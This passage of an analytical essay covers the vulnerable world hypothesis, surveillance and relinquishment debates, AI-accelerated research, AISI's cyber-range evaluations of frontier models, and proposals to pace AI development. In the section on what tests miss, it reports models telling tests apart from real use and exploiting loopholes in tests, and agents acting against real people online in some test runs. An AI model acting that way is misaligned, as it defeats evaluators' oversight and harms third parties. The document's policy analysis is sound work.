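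They don't have to do so with a single measure. If licensing keeps the means from 90% of people and screening stops 90% of the rest, the two together remove 99% of the danger. Four such layers would remove 99.99% if they fail independently. This is a reason to take partial measures more seriously than the table alone suggests. But determined attackers look for ways around every layer, and with easy nukes there would be no scarce material to license.

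Bostrom considers several other solutions and finds them too weak to work in general. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

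Bostrom estimates that persuading half of these people to change their minds would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. A single attacker might be enough to devastate civilisation, or it might take thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number would have been enough and half of it would not. If the number required could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the chance of this is about 7.5%.

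The remaining option is policing that intercepts almost everyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something similar, since one that refused could shelter the person who starts a global pandemic. Domestic policing would not stop governments from attacking one another, so Bostrom adds a global authority strong enough to prevent this.

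### How far Bostrom recommends it

Bostrom's conclusion is more limited than the panopticon suggests. He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh. How strong the reason is depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He gives no overall verdict, and suggests that anyone acting on the argument might start with partial measures in the riskiest fields, such as background checks for some laboratory staff. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, so that people would not need their own DNA-making machines. The American rules of November 2026 are less strict and allow the machines, with safeguards.

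Bostrom does give one argument for acting early. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead. International agreement is also slow even when everyone accepts the danger, as the decades of negotiation over nuclear weapons showed. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

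### Is the world vulnerable at all?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, named the opposite view the "friendly world hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with institutions like today's. On this view, governments should ban harmful products such as leaded petrol and leave basic research alone. Nielsen implicitly believed the hypothesis for most of his life but now doubts it, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

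One argument for a friendly world is that if a simple recipe for disaster existed, natural processes would have hit on it by chance during Earth's long history. Nielsen replies that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand chemistry or physics can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants might never have seen fire, but magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry, someone with a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

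The safety record of past inventions is also weak evidence that future ones will be safe. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, guesses that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions so far, counting patents, scientific papers and less tangible ideas. If every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving a billion of them. Tabarrok projects that, on present trends, people might make three billion inventions a year two centuries from now. At the same level of risk, they would have only a 12% chance of surviving that year. The calculation unrealistically treats all inventions as equally risky, but it shows that the record so far cannot rule out a level of risk that would become intolerable if invention sped up.

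### A state that could police invention

Tabarrok nevertheless argues against Bostrom that the proposed remedy, a world state, is itself among the worst hazards. Governments have come closer than anyone else to devastating civilisation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state could prevent dangerous inventions only by staying in power, so it would have a motive to crush dissent and block any technology that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want powerful AI to analyse its recordings and perhaps nuclear weapons to deter rebellion, both of which Bostrom mentions. Its power would not guarantee good decisions, since existing governments often subsidise things that harm the public.

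Readers objected that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's conditional analysis as a recommendation. The complaint is mostly fair, although Bostrom encourages the misreading in his summary for policymakers, where he writes that a general defence against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom also acknowledges much of the danger, warning that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

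Bostrom replies that engineers might design the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic after an attack. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because American rules on pathogens tightened mainly after shocks. But a careful system could also make later abuse easier, and Bostrom offers no way to tell which effect would be larger.

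Whether surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how vulnerable the world is. If a surveillance state had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over a century would be 39%. That is much better than the near-certain catastrophe in the example of the million people, but it would be a terrible risk to take in a world that was not vulnerable.

Nielsen hopes to avoid the choice with what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least the freedoms people have today. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, but that technology companies seem to have done much less harm. Past surveillance systems mostly had little outside oversight, so he expects that much better ones are possible. However, Apple can't arrest anyone, while a system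 that stops attacks must be connected to people who can. Nielsen has not yet proposed a design that would restrain them.

### Protections that a ban would block

Tabarrok also argues that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. Good vaccines or protective masks might defeat an engineered virus without any surveillance, and restricting research may also delay these defences. Restrictions also bind the wrong people. For example, a United Nations ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop companies that make fuel for power stations but not North Korea. Tabarrok therefore favours broad, fast research to produce antidotes sooner.

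One reader pointed out that an antidote protects people only once it is in use. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. Bostrom adds that some protections may be far harder to develop than the weapons they counter, or may never work well enough.

Even if every dangerous invention has an antidote, the antidote may come too late. Suppose ten dangerous inventions lie ahead, and each is fatal unless its antidote is invented first. If the order within each pair is random, the chance that every antidote comes before its danger is one in 1,024. If people could raise the odds for each pair from 50% to 90%, the chance of surviving all ten would rise to 35%. Influencing the order of inventions could therefore matter a great deal, even if people eventually invent everything.

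### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The book chapter *Differential technology development* suggests that the earliest attempt at this came from the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical.

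Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in an article also called *Differential technology development*, distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. Defensive technologies limit the harm another technology does, as vaccines do. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and substitutes provide its benefits in another way. They model their approach on efforts to limit climate change by promoting low-emission energy, so that the substitute arrives sooner. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

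Researchers who doubt that they can influence when a technology arrives often say that if they don't invent it, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a researcher whose work made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting money and effort. Small changes in timing can also matter. If an invention carries a 10% yearly risk until a defence is ready, having the defence one month earlier avoids a risk of about 0.8%.

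Markets alone do not supply enough protection, because people can benefit from a safer world without paying for it. Nielsen suggests a tax on technologies for the harm they do to others, much like a carbon tax. But such a tax is much easier to calculate for damage already done than for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the related point that AI systems that do research might speed up work on safety less than work on new abilities, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

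*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about letting dangerous abilities spread and relying on protective technology, because the protection would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to favouring defence alongside other controls. The paper accepts that a defensive approach may avoid some risks.

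Regulators could also limit how fast a dangerous technology develops and adjust the limit as they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that nobody can undo. People learn about its dangers both by developing it and by waiting, so restraint today keeps open the option of stopping later. In the model, adjustable limits work well even if the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or what it wants, which makes them more practical than a rule that requires complete foresight. But the benefit depends on learning something while waiting, and Collingridge's example of the car shows that this is not guaranteed.

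### Bill Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop some research altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) might copy themselves, and that making them would require no rare materials or large factories. He feared that small groups could therefore cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

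Joy rejected the hope that defensive technology would arrive in time. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed releasing tiny machines to destroy dangerous self-copying ones, like an immune system for the planet. Joy replied that such a shield might attack living things. The only realistic alternative he saw was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is close to Tanny's proposal but covers only particular fields of science.

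Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them. This reasoning holds even when a rival cheats, as the Soviet Union did on the treaty that followed. However, it applies much less well to technologies that companies expect to sell. Joy admitted that enforcing relinquishment of these would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

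The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted most of Joy's warning but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he objected that nobody could halt nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because engineers in many industries keep making things smaller. He argued that abandoning a whole field would deprive patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, or could make self-copying machines depend on instructions from a secure central computer.

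Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as encouraging evidence. They also copy themselves, but he estimated that their damage was less than a tenth of 1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected people to respond even more vigorously to a threat that could kill. The main weakness of the comparison is that a company can restore its files from a backup and learn from the attack, while deaths can't be reversed. Governments also haven't always responded vigorously to lethal threats, as the long wait for binding rules on screening DNA orders shows.

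Later events favour Kurzweil's narrower approach over Joy's broader one. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria, which would allow most mirror chemistry, has won wide support. Joy's predictions about timing were also uneven. He expected the breakthrough to machines that assemble products molecule by molecule to come within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which seems much more plausible now than it did in 2000. If governments had followed his advice, they would have restricted both nanotechnology and AI.

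### Who could tell which inventions protect?

All the milder proposals require someone to judge a technology before its effects are known. Bostrom acknowledges that this is impossible in his original urn metaphor, where no one can predict the colour of a ball before drawing it. He suggests imagining that each ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. The likely effects of some technologies are clear enough in advance. Better air filters and outbreak monitoring protect people from many diseases and are of little use to an attacker. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would make electricity slightly cheaper but make a nuclear bomb much easier to build.

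The clues are weaker when research is further from a finished product. Tabarrok points out that nobody working on early quantum mechanics could have known it would lead to nuclear weapons. Research on making vaccines cheaply may also make pathogens cheaper to produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends favouring protective technologies, but warns that even apparently peaceful ones could cause massive harm. Tabarrok concludes that governments should fund promising protections and avoid bans, because mistakenly subsidising a technology does less damage than mistakenly banning it. This is a sensible default for basic research, but it fails if the subsidised technology is a black ball.

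A technology can also protect one country while endangering everyone. In Bostrom's example, a sensor that finds enemy submarines seems defensive but rewards a first strike, because it removes the enemy's ability to retaliate. An engineer who knows exactly how the sensor works could miss this danger, which a nuclear strategist would see at once. Nielsen observes that a threat often comes from one field and the defence against it from another, and that people judge what is possible largely by their own training. A panel drawn from several fields is therefore well suited to choosing which technologies to advance, provided it judges specific inventions whose likely uses can already be foreseen.

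## Advanced AI: one technology that produces many hazards

Experts can't judge a general-purpose AI model before anyone builds it, as they can a submarine sensor that will do one thing. The same model can write software, explain virology and break into computer networks, and its developers discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. AI may also speed up research in other fields, which would produce the rising rate of new hazards that Tanny assumed but did not demonstrate.

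### Ideas were getting harder to find

Before AI could do research, the best evidence suggested that each researcher was achieving less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers in several fields with the progress they made. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in work on crops and medicine. Across the American economy, it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

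This finding counts against Tanny's view that each discovery speeds up the next. Technology kept advancing because governments and companies hired more researchers, and they can't keep doubling the number. But the finding also suggests that a cheap and fast-growing supply of AI systems that can do research could change the trend.

### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in March 2025 that AI will provide this supply. Their paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reasons in five steps:

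1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows far faster. The computing power available to run models increases about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these allow about 25 times as many copies each year.
3. AI systems will probably do as much research as all human researchers within twenty years, and perhaps much sooner.
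4. AI research effort will keep growing quickly after that, so total research effort will too.
5. Technology will therefore advance much faster, even after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and for researchers who duplicate one another's work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time. At 4% a year, that growth would take 163 years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, so it increases 600-fold in four years and ten-million-fold over the decade.

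Bloom's finding makes the task harder but not impossible. If technology advanced ten times faster, researchers would use up the easier ideas ten times faster, and would have to double their effort every 16 months instead of every 13 years. In the conservative scenario, effort doubles about every five months, which is faster than required.

The trends might not last that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that returns from larger training runs already seemed to be diminishing in 2025, and that electricity shortages will probably limit the size of those runs within a decade. AI could also improve its own software, with each generation of models building a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse see about an even chance that this progress would keep accelerating, and leave it out of the conservative scenario. They also warn that tests of AI use short, well-defined problems, whereas researchers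 must choose their problems and wait for results.

Physical experiments are a more serious obstacle. An AI system might design a drug in an hour, but trials in patients would still take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that with far more thinking available, people could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that progress could be very fast on average even if some fields made none. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million.

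The reply about averages is correct, but it offers little reassurance about safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields such as drug development. People could therefore learn new ways to attack computers or design harmful proteins years before they finish testing new vaccines. Advocates of differential technology development want protective technologies to come before dangerous ones.

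### What 2026 has shown

Progress in 2026 was uneven in roughly this way. AI systems produced major results in mathematics, many with proofs that software can check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours. The model also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data.

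AI's ability to work alone has also grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They cited evidence that the length of task models could complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about threefold a year. In its own work on hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later noted that figures from the non-profit METR implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, or about sevenfold growth a year. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that two models released in 2026 were even further ahead on hacking tasks, though AISI thought it unclear whether this was a new, faster trend.

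People still have to check some of the results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts may still need to check that the theorem states what its authors think it does.

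The evidence for acceleration is strong in mathematics and software but much weaker in fields that depend on slow experiments. Tanny's premise is therefore more plausible than it was in 2020, but nobody has shown that technology as a whole is advancing ten times faster.

Even partial acceleration would be a problem for institutions that didn't speed up as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such acceleration to a world in which technology advances at its usual rate but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times faster, the 19 months NIH took to issue interim rules on recombinant DNA would contain about sixteen years of technical change at the usual rate.

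### Hazards that cross every boundary

Specialised management works best when officials can tell which specialist should handle a hazard, but one AI product can create work for several specialists. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't avoid the hazard just by leaving hacking out of the training.

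The same models can also pose biological risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Specialised AI tools had already produced protein designs that screening of DNA orders missed.

Existing safety standards fit such models poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that most AI standards date from a time when each system had a narrow purpose. An assessor starts with the intended use and then considers foreseeable misuse. EPA found this hard even for methylene chloride, which had 53 uses. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, and its abilities also depend on the instructions and tools that people give it.

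The control lag was shorter than for nuclear weapons but still long for software. In February 2018, 26 researchers warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective. China introduced binding rules for chatbots in 2023, mostly about their content. In August 2025, about seven and a half years after the warning, the European Union's AI Act began requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The act covers many hazards at once and lets the European Commission withdraw a model from the market. The United States has no comparable federal law. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management elsewhere was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some of it.

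### How a government tests a model

AISI is a cross-cutting body for a single technology. It was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its staff examine what such systems can do in hacking, chemistry and biology. Unlike the old Office of Technology Assessment, it runs its own experiments. AISI can test a model before its release if the developer provides access, but it can't forbid the release.

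In AISI's simplest hacking tests, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack on a simulated company would take a human expert about 20 hours.

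| Results published (2026) | Simulated network | Defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower, an industrial site | Weak | Mythos Preview did not finish |
| May | Both of the above | Weak | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
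| December | Zero Energy | Hardened, but with nobody responding to the attack | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed |

AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped to review the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weaknesses for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found ways into the network that its builders had not intended.

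The first models to beat the network did so the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had received only a goal, and they reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

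The result doesn't show that these models could break into any given company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies, did not use cloud services. A mistake in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

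Even with these caveats, the test is not useful for comparing future models. Once a model succeeds every time, AISI can tell whether the next one is better only by measuring how quickly or cheaply it succeeds. AISI must then build a harder test, which took five months last time.

The results also had a limited effect on the model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it later that month. OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which it applies to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thought the test supported that rating. OpenAI still released the model, relying on the safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

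### What tests can miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the models' results. Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem, which chemists and virologists do not face: AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

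Testing can itself be dangerous. In one July 2026 AISI test, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Governments without such an institute must rely more on what companies tell them. National security experts think the US government cannot verify AI companies' claims (Geller, 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*).

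Bengio and colleagues describe the outcome as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed first. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, though there is much less time to gather evidence than there was with the car. A rule that names particular AI tests may be out of date within months, whereas a ban on leaded petrol would have been useful even if it had taken years to write.

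### A weakness in the internet's codes

Companies' own tests produced the clearest early warning of 2026. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected methods.

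The companies told the US government first and have not revealed which methods are affected or how they found the weaknesses. They saw no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that encryption in general is not about to collapse. The Record reported that the US government had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

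A replacement already existed, partly by luck. In 2024 NIST published methods to protect data from future quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Work on one hazard therefore provided a defence against another, as McDougall had suggested might happen.

Installing the defence will take much longer than finding the weakness did. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies supported the US government's call for everyone to hurry. Hospitals and water companies have far fewer engineers to make the switch. They already had reason to worry, because more than 100 companies had warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled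 attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

The two companies faced a milder version of the problem in Bostrom's story about Leo Szilard. People will replace their encryption sooner if they know why it matters, but attackers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Warning people while withholding the details was a reasonable compromise, though it means most outside experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are.

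Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument because others could do the same.

### AI as the missing expert

AI might also relieve the shortage of experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one AI system could master many fields and apply ideas from one to another. The scientists who identified nuclear winter and the danger of mirror bacteria combined fields in this way with great difficulty. If AI made such expertise easy to obtain, a small agency could search for connections between fields that no committee would have time to consider.

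This is the best answer to the warehouse analogy, because the technology that produces hazards faster would also help experts handle more of them. The cryptographic discoveries show that this approach can work, since AI helped researchers find a hazard before any publicly known attack had exploited it.

However, AI has so far helped more with knowledge than with control. People must still replace the encryption, and governments must still agree on laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves doubt that people can leave every problem to future AI, because some problems will arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to handle them. Regulators who relied on AI advisers would also need to check whether the advice was honest, and Bengio and colleagues' findings suggest that this will be hard to test.

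### Proposals to slow the pace

Some people who work on AI therefore want the power to slow it down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Like Barnett, the signatories wanted to make restraint possible before anyone needed it.

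Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside AI companies and a power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

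A fixed wait would have the greatest effect when development was fastest. If a company needed four months to build each generation of models, a wait of 75 days would make each cycle about 60% longer. If AI reduced that time to two weeks, the same wait would make each cycle more than six times as long, and the company could complete only about four generations a year. The real effect would be smaller if people and older models continued working on the next generation during the wait.

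Testers would have time to examine a model during the wait, since AISI needed only four days for its main tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the wait would be too short to design another Zero Energy, so testers would have to prepare harder tests in advance.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish testing, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

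| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A new regulator that could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Acts at release, when the company may already be using the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, legal liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

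The SAFE AI Act comes closest to process-level oversight, because it would let the government limit the pace of development itself. But its 18-month delay is long for this technology. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow about twentyfold in that time. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Who would gain and who would comply?

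David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies want rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. It deserves attention because Amodei runs a leading AI company, and large firms can pay for audits more easily than small ones. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and choosing the evaluators themselves. A company's interest in a rule also doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. Airlines and passengers, for example, both benefit from public confidence in air safety.

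Foreign competition is a harder problem, because slowing American companies could let rivals catch up. A six-month lead would disappear after two 90-day waits if rivals kept working at full speed. Hacking ability also spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the latest jumps in ability.

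Supporters reply that they are asking for an international effort, and that rivals who learn by copying American models would slow down when progress on those models slowed. An international effort would need a way to check compliance. It could control advanced chips and large data centres, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed to control uranium, because training the most capable models requires a great many chips. But better algorithms weaken that control, much as centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could train the same model after three years with one twenty-seventh of the computing power, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites.

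Slower development would also delay benefits, including new medicines and better defences against hackers. As with the pause in the growth model, the delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to build protection. In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, hospitals, banks and governments can use the time before attackers have a similar model to replace vulnerable encryption.
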